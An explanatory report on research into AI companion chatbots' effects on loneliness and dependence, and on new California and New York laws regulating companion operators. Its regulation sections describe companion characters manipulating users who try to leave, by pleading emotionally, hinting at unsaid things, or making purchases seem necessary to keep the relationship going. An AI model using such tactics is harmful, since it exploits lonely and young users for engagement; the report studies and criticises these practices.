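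Researchers have no agreed test for dependence on a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that some researchers adapt questionnaires about addiction to smartphones, social media or the internet, and others write their own. The questions may cover craving, withdrawal and loss of other interests.

According to the review, the scales have two weaknesses. Some mix emotional dependence with practical reliance, so a person who can't write a work email without ChatGPT may score about the same as one who can't sleep without saying goodnight to a character. Others measure strong attachment but not whether it causes harm.

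Two large trials tried to measure dependence more specifically. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, measured emotional dependence and problematic use on separate scales from 1 to 5. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) asked people every week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and also tracked how much they liked the chatbot. Addiction researchers consider it a warning sign when someone wants a thing more while enjoying it less.

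### Relief in the short term

The best-known evidence that companions help is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026). De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments, whereas earlier researchers had mostly interviewed people who already used the apps, and people who found an app useless would have left. A conversation with a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In another of the experiments, which lasted a week, the companion also reduced loneliness. Loneliness fell more when people felt heard.

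A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia had a less favourable result. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

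The two results conflict less than they seem. A companion can improve someone's evening without changing how lonely they feel two weeks later. The student pairs also had an advantage because they had met briefly in person first and because a student can introduce their partner to more people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. If it didn't, the trial left out a feature that companion apps rely on.

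*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. It also found no significant overall effect on social health, though with so few participants it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### Do lonely people choose companions, or do companions make people lonely?

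Surveys of existing users tend to be less favorable to companion products. Zhang and colleagues found in a 2025 survey of Character.AI users that people who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on wellbeing than other users. That is the gap between an average person and someone who scores lower than about 69% of people. The gap was wider among those who used the service intensively or told it a lot about themselves.

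Time on the app did not by itself explain the gap, because more intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. People who spend hours on adventure stories with a character may be doing fine.

A survey like this can't show that companionship lowered anyone's wellbeing, because lonely people may be more likely to look for a companion. Suppose 20 of 100 people are lonely, and 30% of the lonely and 10% of the others start using a companion app that has no effect on loneliness. The app then has 14 users, six of them lonely. In a survey, 43% of users would be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users.

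The same survey could find more loneliness among users than non-users even if the app reduced loneliness. If two of the six lonely users stopped being lonely because of the app, 29% of users would still be lonely, well above the rate for everyone else.

Something else could also cause both loneliness and app use. A person who has just moved to a new city may feel lonely and have free evenings for an app. Stanford HAI reported the study's publication in a journal under a headline that went further than a single survey can support, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

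Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers see which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company. People who increased this use also felt more isolated four months later.

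That is some of the better evidence that AI companionship can make loneliness worse, but the result depends on how the researchers measured loneliness. The increase appeared on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Something else could also have caused the increase, even though the chatbot use came first. For example, someone whose marriage is failing might turn to a chatbot in March and feel more isolated in July because of the marriage.

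The 12-month follow-up of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern but is weaker evidence of cause. How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. People who were using them more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. For intensity of use, each extra standard deviation was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation less of that time was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a very small drop in wellbeing, roughly 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra use.

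Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. Chatbot use may have taken the place of time with friends, or people who already saw few friends may have kept using chatbots. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Heavy users were less likely to return, and the researchers could only partly correct for that.

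### What randomised trials add

A randomised trial assigns people to products by chance, so each group should start with a similar number of lonely people. If one group is lonelier at the end, the product probably caused the difference.

But a trial gives this protection only for what the researchers randomised. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day but let them decide how much longer to continue.

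In the first version of the paper, people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though the advantage shrank with heavy use. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier and less dependent than people who had open-ended chats. A later version reported no significant effects of voice or topic, so these differences are weak evidence for choosing one design over another.

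The more consistent finding was that people who chatted longer were lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to chat, so this part of the trial, like a survey, can't show whether longer use caused these outcomes. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

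### Reading an effect size

That trial found a real link between daily use and dependence, but it was small for most people. Each standard deviation of extra daily use went with 0.106 more points on the dependence scale, which runs from 1 to 5. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. If the standard deviation were five minutes, for example, five extra minutes a day would go with 0.106 more points.

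| Participant | Minutes a day | Standard deviations from the average | Expected difference in dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any use | 0 | −1.1 | −0.11 points |
| Average user | 5.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly heavy user | 10.32 | +1 | +0.11 points |
| Heaviest user | 27.65 | +4.5 | +0.47 points |

On a scale that spans four points, the average user would score about a tenth of a point higher than someone who hardly used the chatbot, a difference neither person would be likely to notice. The heaviest user would score almost half a point above average, which could matter, especially to someone who already scored high.

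The result for the heaviest user depends on the assumed standard deviation. A standard deviation of three minutes would give a difference of 0.79 points. The difference can't be less than about 0.22 points, because times between 0 and 27.65 minutes with that average can't have a standard deviation above 10.9 minutes.

Even the trial's heaviest participant used ChatGPT for only about a third of the 80 minutes a day that Character.AI reported for its average user. Extending the trial's trend to 80 minutes would be guesswork, because dependence might level off or rise faster after half an hour.

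### What happens when a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the traits that distinguish companions from other chatbots. They adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, talked about its supposed feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and had them chat with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

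People who got relationship-seeking versions became more attached than those who got relationship-avoiding ones. The table shows the differences on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Difference with a relationship-seeking chatbot |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Relying on the chatbot between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
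| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The chatbot's appeal faded faster than users' attachment to it. Relationship-seeking versions started with an 11-point lead in how engaging users found them, but that lead fell to four points by the twentieth session. Over the month, users felt sadder at parting with the chatbot and less understood by it.

Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the strongest attachment, while the most intense one put people off. This matters for ordinary assistants as well as companions, because the researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the level that produced the most attachment.

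The month of chatting did not measurably improve people's health. Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the chatbot had practically the same effect on emotional health, and the small difference in social health could easily be due to chance. People felt a little better right after talking to the relationship-seeking versions, but that effect faded.

About 23% of participants became sadder about parting with the chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers call signs of dependency formation. Relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, compared with relationship-avoiding versions. Relationship-seeking versions that discussed emotional subjects produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with relationship-avoiding versions that discussed politics.

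The participants showed a pattern in their ratings, which is much less than an addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sad when something ends. Kirk and colleagues also let participants say goodbye at the end, which took extra time, and 44% did. But overall, similar numbers said goodbye to the warm and cold versions, so their behavior supports the finding less clearly than their self-reports do.

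### What happens when people stop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the newest large trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Its members also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some participants had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT, and others felt less distracted. Emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

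This is good evidence that AI use can displace human contact, but it doesn't show much about companions, because about 84% of participants mainly used ChatGPT for productivity and about a fifth had never used AI socially. A companion might displace more contact, because it takes the place of a friend as well as a colleague, or less, if the user would otherwise have been alone.

The participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to give up AI may expect to become more sociable. Two weeks after the trial ended, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations. By then only 442 people were still answering, and among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. Either a lasting habit of asking other people for help or the loss of participants could explain the remaining difference in loneliness.

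None of these trials treated participants for longer than a month, and most used a general assistant or a chatbot built for research. Participants were volunteers who followed a schedule, whereas companion users choose a character they like, can talk to it all night and may keep it for years. A trial could ask regular users of Replika or Character.AI to stop for several weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users, but no one appears to have published such a trial. The researchers would have to protect people who found stopping distressing, who would also be the most useful people to study.

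### The case that companions help some people

Average results near zero can hide benefits for some users. Someone who is housebound, or awake and frightened at three in the morning, may not have a friend to text, so the fair comparison for them is with having no one to talk to. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the student trial and the year-long survey, explains that she thinks chips are worth having if you are starving but shouldn't replace better food.

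Some evidence suggests that the loneliest users gain the most. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people. Like the surveys that found harm, that study does not establish cause and effect.

Chatbots can also help people have difficult conversations with other people. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with AI were more likely to go through with it than those who used AI for something unrelated. Socially anxious users might get similar help from a companion, if the practice leads to a real conversation.

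Chatbots built for mental health treatment have better evidence. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found that these chatbots could reduce depression and distress in some settings. Most of the trials were short, and their results varied widely. A treatment programme with set exercises is also very different from a flirtatious character with no therapeutic plan, so companion operators can't assume the results apply to their products.

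*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which companions improved users' mental health but could damage their relationships with other people. Both effects were stronger when the companion appeared in augmented reality, which places a digital character in a view of the user's surroundings.

### Who is most at risk?

People with few friends are the most obvious risk group, but the evidence that they are at greater risk is weaker than it seems. In a 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, and they disclosed more about themselves. But network size, age, gender and other background factors together explained only about 3% of the variation in who wanted companionship. The survey also found no sign that companionship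 made up for having few friends.

How a person uses a companion may be more informative. Heavy use combined with a lot of personal disclosure was associated with the lowest wellbeing among people seeking companionship. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, and people who became attached easily tended to end up lonelier. These correlations could help an operator decide whom to check on, but they don't show that reducing disclosure or trust would protect anyone.

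How long someone has used a product may also matter. When Zhao and colleagues blocked participants' access to ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer, while their usual daily minutes of use made no difference. An operator that looked only for very long sessions could therefore miss people who had gradually arranged their lives around the product.

Loneliness is particularly hard to use as a warning sign, because lonely people may benefit most from companions and also be harmed most by them. De Freitas has advised particular care with products for older people and young men, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, since both groups include many lonely people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* distinguishes talking to a companion from finding it difficult to do without one. For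 example, someone who chats for ten minutes after breakfast does not have the same problem as someone who panics when the app is down.

The public worries most about adolescents, the group researchers know least about. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* describes the evidence on them as growing but uneven, and says many of the concerns about dependence come from studies of adults. There appears to be no randomised trial of a companion product with adolescents. Teenagers are still learning how relationships work, which is a good reason to expect larger effects than in adults, but nobody has measured the difference.

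Research on teenagers mostly describes their experiences. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* sorted Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers into 53 topics, including attachment, replacing friends with a companion, and trouble at school. These discussions show that some young people have these problems, but they can't show how many do, because people who are coping well have less reason to post. A survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support, but using one for support does not mean depending on it.

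### Deaths and other acute harm

Trials of a few thousand people can't measure the risk of rare crises. Even if none of the 2,028 people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had had a serious crisis, the risk could have been as high as about one in 700 over the four weeks, by a standard statistical rule. Among 12 million users, that would mean nearly 18,000 people in crisis. The researchers also monitored participants' welfare throughout, which an ordinary app may not do.

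Families have alleged in lawsuits that chatbots contributed to the deaths of young users. Megan Garcia's case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether Character.AI caused her son's death.

A user's death doesn't by itself show that a companion was responsible, because people in crisis often look for someone to talk to. Talking to a companion may make some of them safer, and Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots have helped prevent suicides. To judge a particular case, investigators need to read the conversations and find out what was happening in the person's life and whether the product responded to signs of danger. Researchers estimating the overall risk would also need to know how many users reach a crisis and how often similar people do so without a companion.

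## What do US laws require of companion operators?

State laws set most of the requirements for companion operators in the United States. They require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI, refer people in crisis to help, and limit what characters do with minors. Only a few restrict how operators make money, and nearly all of those protect only minors.

At the start of September 2026, 12 US states had companion bot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027.

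California and New York have since each added a second, stricter law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on September 10. It is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Article 48 on October 28.

| Law | Start | Whom it protects | Who can enforce it | What a violation can cost |
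|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | All users | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra duties for known minors until 2027 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, SB 1119 | January 2027, but July for most duties | Minors | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm | Up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional, plus damages |
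| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

All 12 states require operators to disclose that a companion is not human. New York requires the most regular notices. Article 47, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires operators to notify users at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Someone who chats for two hours in one sitting would see only the opening notice. The law doesn't define when one interaction ends and another begins, as Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out.

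California requires operators to tell adults that a companion is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. An operator whose companion is an anime vampire could argue that it doesn't need a notice. Washington also requires operators to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whether the user is an adult or a minor.

New York assemblymember Alex Bores has argued that people start to treat AI as human even when they know they are using AI, and that a reminder interrupts this process, according to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. Even if he is right, the notice only warns users and doesn't restrict what the operator can sell.

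### Crisis protocols

All 12 laws also require a crisis protocol, usually as a condition of offering the product. In New York, an operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write, and refer those users to a service such as the 988 crisis line. California's SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing the companion from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services. The operator must publish the protocol's details on its website.

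From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. This would be the first regular count of its kind, but it will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the detector is too sensitive.

Tobey and colleagues found that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to take further steps when people show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, operators must draw on clinical best practices when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral.

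SB 1119 adds duties toward minors starting in July 2027. If an operator concludes that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It should not notify the parent if doing so could put the child at serious risk, and it must tell the child about any notification. An operator that learns of a death or serious self-harm connected with its chats must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would also preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

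### Finding out who is a minor

Most of the earlier state laws protect minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. This gives operators little reason to find out users' ages. SB 1119 removes the advantage of not knowing by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to treat every user as a child.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how the age check should work. Another California law requires phone and computer operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens a companion app, the operator must request a signal that gives one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. For web users, who may arrive without a signal, the operator must meet the standard in California's social media law. The state's draft regulations would not accept a typed birth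 date as proof, but they would allow a face-scan age estimate, an identity document, or a cryptographic method that confirms whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

An operator can avoid checking ages by treating every user as a child, but the protections for children include a ban on simulated romance, so it could no longer sell romantic companions to adults. An operator may instead exclude minors altogether. It would still have to check ages and, from July, publish a description of how it does so, but it would be exempt from most of the other duties.

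New York's Article 48, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits operators from offering 12 "unsafe" features unless they have checked that the user is not a minor. Until the attorney general's own rules apply, operators can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Operators must offer more than one method of checking, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Adults who refuse every method will get the same restricted companion as minors.

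### What characters may do with minors

Both new laws ban sexually explicit content with minors, encouragement of self-harm, and attempts to keep children from seeking help from adults. They differ most in how they treat ordinary companionship.

| May a character do this with a minor? | California, SB 1119 | New York, Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be human or to have feelings | No | No |
| Act as a romantic partner | No | No |
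| Act as a friend | Yes, without claiming a special understanding or encouraging emotional reliance | No |
| Flatter the user | Not excessively | No |
| Offer personal opinions | Yes | No |
| Ask unprompted questions about emotions | Yes | No |
| Recall personal matters from an earlier session | Only with a parent's permission, or with safeguards from age 16 | No |

New York's list restricts the persona, the memory and the human-like cues, which are the three layers that turn a language model into a companion. A chatbot that follows these restrictions may still be useful, but it would hardly be a companion.

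The laws also set different standards of care. SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the banned behaviour, so an operator that tested its product well has a defence if the product still gives one bad reply. New York's Article 48 prohibits features that produce the banned output "at any point" in an interaction, and its text includes no similar defence. Because language models are prone to flattery, even a careful operator could occasionally break this rule. Connecticut's law, which Tobey and colleagues describe, is also strict, because it forbids offering a companion to minors if the operator could reasonably foresee that the product is capable of certain harmful interactions.

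New York's ban on memory could also make a companion less safe. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, Article 48 appears to prevent the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday, because the text, unlike SB 1119, has no exception for safety. The New York attorney general can write regulations under the law, which could address the problem.

Several states also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Colorado extends its restriction to other licensed professionals, including dietitians and lawyers. SB 1119 bars a companion from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device.

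### Engagement tactics and time limits

SB 1119 is unusual in limiting how long minors can chat. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, the default settings for a child must:

- limit a continuous session to one hour
- limit total chat with the operator's companions to two hours a day
- turn off push notifications
- turn off memory of earlier conversations

Only a parent can change these settings. The settings stay on if the child has no linked parent account, so a teenager whose parents ignore the app will have the strictest version. Operators may leave memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if they have controls that stop memory from weakening their safety measures. Parents can block a child under 16 from the companion entirely.

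The time limits reduce income from messages and advertising, though they also reduce compute use under a flat subscription. The daily limit equals the reported average daily use across all Character.AI users, so in a similar product it would cut off many typical sessions as well as extreme ones.

The new laws also cover some of the tactics that researchers have found companions using when users say goodbye. SB 1119 requires operators to take measures to stop characters from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child should return frequently. Article 48 bans "emotional appeals", which would include a character pleading that it will suffer if the user leaves. The tactic that worked best in experiments, a hint that the character had one more thing to say, is harder to classify because it delays a break without openly discouraging one and makes no obvious appeal to emotion.

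Neither law stops an operator from training its models for engagement. Article 48 bans outputs that "optimize user engagement" only when they override the product's safety guardrails. CHAI and Meta could still choose the version of a model that brings minors back most often, if it avoided the prohibited behaviour. Some other state laws come closer to banning ordinary engagement tactics. They require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent certain practices, and Tobey and colleagues give points and rewards as an example. Daily gifts of free currency, which several companion apps use, could fall under those rules when the user is a minor.

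### Advertising and spending

From July 2027, SB 1119 will also limit how operators earn advertising money from children in California. They can't target advertisements using a child's activity on other companies' sites and apps or personal information from the child's chats, and they can't sell that personal information. Contextual advertising remains legal if the operator labels it. These advertisements may reflect the child's age, approximate location and device, and any interest in a product the child expresses during that session. A teenager who asks about running shoes could see an advertisement for shoes, but the operator could not add the request to a lasting profile.

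Operators can sell things to children, but SB 1119 restricts characters from soliciting gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". For example, a character shouldn't tell a 15-year-old that it will leave unless she buys gems, but the app could sell her gems through an ordinary shop screen.

New York limits spending more directly, but mainly in games. The state's Safe By Design Act, also in force from January 1, 2027, includes a rule for certain gaming platforms where users can buy digital currency and exchange it back into money. These platforms must let parents set a monthly spending limit for a child or decline to set one, according to the New York State Senate's *Privacy by default and parental approvals* (2026). The law also requires social and gaming platforms with built-in companions to turn the companions off for minors unless a parent turns them on, which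 could affect Meta's characters on Instagram. A parent's approval would not override Article 48, so the characters still couldn't act as the child's friend.

| Rule | Does it reach the revenue model? |
|---|---|
| Notices that the companion is AI | No, these are warnings |
| Crisis referrals and reports | No, though they add costs |
| Session and daily limits for minors | Yes, by limiting messages and advertising views |
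| No push notifications or memory by default | Yes, by removing reasons to return and subscribe |
| Limits on points and rewards for minors | Yes, by restricting a common way to encourage daily use |
| Ban on romance with minors | Yes, by ending sales of romantic companions to them |
| Limits on advertising to minors | Yes, by making each advertisement less valuable |
| Limits on appeals for gifts | Partly, since the operator can still sell the gifts |

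The rules in the lower six rows don't apply to adults whose age the operator has confirmed. These companion laws barely restrict how operators make money from adults.

### Audits and the right to sue

Starting in July 2027, SB 1119 will require operators that admit children to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed companion. They must also publish a child safety policy. For products already on the market, the first independent audit is due by January 1, 2029, with further audits every two years. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on what happens to another bill, but both set the same timetable.

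Most dedicated companion companies won't need an audit for years, because the requirement exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. Character.AI's revenue in its best month works out to about $64 million a year, and CHAI reports a little over $100 million. The first companies to need audits will therefore be much larger ones, if their assistants or characters meet the definition of a companion. The risk assessment requirement has no revenue exemption.

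The penalties could still be serious for a small operator. One negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could cost $5 million under SB 1119, nearly as much as Character.AI earned in its best month. In New York, Article 47's maximum of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million over a year. Article 48 does not specify whether a "violation" is one message, one user or one faulty feature, and the maximum total penalty depends heavily on which it is.

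California lets users sue, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. SB 243 lets people sue if a violation injures them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. SB 1119 gives children and their parents a similar right, but emotional harm must involve serious distress and financial losses must exceed $1,000. A teenager who spent $60 a month on messages would take 17 months to pass the financial threshold.

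Legislators removed stronger rights from both bills before passing them. New York's bill originally let injured users sue for punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. If a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm themselves and the person then did so, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company showed otherwise. That presumption would have helped families with the hardest part of these cases, proving the cause. Earlier digests of SB 1119 on CalMatters include punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk to minors, but the bill that passed contains neither.

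States can also use older consumer protection laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Because these laws also protect adults, they may be the more important constraint on how operators treat paying customers.

### Where federal action stands

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would go further than California's or New York's law by banning AI companions for minors nationwide. It would also require age verification and repeated notices that the chatbot is not human. Congress had not enacted it by late October 2026, when ABC News carried a report describing Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

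Congress could also pass a law that overrides the states' rules (known as pre-emption). President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. In the same order, Trump asked for a proposal for a national law that would leave state child safety protections in place. Companion laws for minors are therefore less vulnerable than most state AI rules. Operators would be taking a considerable risk if they delayed compliance in the hope that the federal government would override state laws.

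The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, test for harm and protect children. Their answers could fill some of the largest gaps in public knowledge, such as how much operators earn from longer use. The inquiry is a study, so it creates no safety duties, but the agency could use what it learns in later cases.

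### The argument over the new laws

Supporters say companies had their chance to protect children but put growth first. Kristen Gonzalez, the New York senator who sponsored Article 48, accused AI companies of having "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers" (quoted in LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for tougher rules on large technology companies, stressed that industry had not written the bill. More than 20 organisations and 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed it.

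Both laws had wide political support. California's Senate approved the final version of SB 1119 39 to 0, and New York's Assembly passed its bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. OpenAI backed SB 1119, although the law may well apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI is large enough to afford the audits, and one demanding law in California may suit it better than a dozen conflicting ones.

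Business groups objected that the bills covered too much. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) argued in May that New York's draft would "effectively ban minors" from educational and research tools. The final law exempts research and technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general homework assistant would not qualify for the exemption. Still, "ban" overstates the law's effect, because operators can serve minors if they turn off the prohibited features. The more convincing complaint is that no one can guarantee a language model will never flatter a child or express an opinion.

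Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, made a similar complaint to LaCasse, saying it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, "Good question!" might count as flattery. California's reasonable-measures standard works better in such cases, but it gives operators more room to argue that weak safeguards were reasonable.

In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed an early draft unless legislators amended it, but called the bill an important step in the right direction. Legislators later removed punitive damages and the general duty of care, which made the law less risky for businesses. Companies also worry about having to follow different rules in each state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills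 in 37 states this year.

The trial evidence that relationship-seeking chatbots increase attachment supports part of the case for both laws, which restrict much of this behaviour. But the participants were adults, whom the laws mostly don't cover.

### What one operator must do on January 1, 2027

New York requires the most immediate changes from an operator whose companion app has adult and teenage users throughout the United States and earns money from subscriptions and advertising. The operator must already have a crisis protocol there and show the AI notices. From January 1, it must also check a user's age before offering a companion that acts as a friend, claims feelings or remembers personal matters. It must give teenagers and people who haven't passed the check a version without any of the 12 prohibited features. If the app also works as a social platform, with profiles, private messages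 and a feed, the operator must keep its companions off for minors until a parent turns them on.

Article 48 takes effect on January 1 according to the enacted text, and most reports agree. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1 and a memo accompanying the governor's approval that might change the date. An operator would be unwise to rely on the June date.

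In California, operators must keep their published crisis protocols and tell users they are talking to AI if they might otherwise be misled. They must also start determining users' ages or treat everyone as a child. The detailed protections for children don't begin until July 1, but SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect in January. Those rules include the three-hour break reminder and the duty to prevent sexually explicit content.

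California's companion laws therefore appear to have a six-month gap in their specific protections for minors. A separate bill, SB 300, would amend the same section and, if enacted, could affect the gap. LegiScan's *CA SB300* lists it as pending in an Assembly committee in July 2026. Other laws on obscenity and consumer protection still apply, so the operator should keep the old safeguards until the new ones replace them.

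Hawaii's law is already in force, and the operator needs to check the 2027 start date in each of the nine other states. The operator can use one crisis protocol and one set of notices nearly everywhere if it builds them to the strictest standard. The version for teenagers is harder to standardise because a companion that meets California's rules in July could still break New York's by acting as a friend. The operator must either run two versions for teenagers or give every American teenager the one that meets New York's rules.

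## Do the duties change when a companion is sold as entertainment?

Calling a companion entertainment does not remove any duty under the companion laws that California and New York passed in 2025, because both laws define a companion by its features. An operator can avoid some duties by changing those features. It is less clear when families can sue over what a character writes. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of a mother's case against Character.AI proceed and declined to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies settled before a higher court could consider the question.

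### How the two laws define a companion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, whether romantic or platonic. The system must do all of the following:

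- remember earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the chat and encourage further use
- ask emotional questions that go beyond a direct reply to the user
- keep up a dialogue about matters personal to the user

California defines a companion product by what it can do, while New York defines it by what its designers built it to do. The operator of a role-play app could argue in New York that it built a tool for fiction, not a simulated relationship. That argument is much weaker in California, because many Character.AI users call its characters friends. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader, since it does not require a product to have memory or ask unprompted questions.

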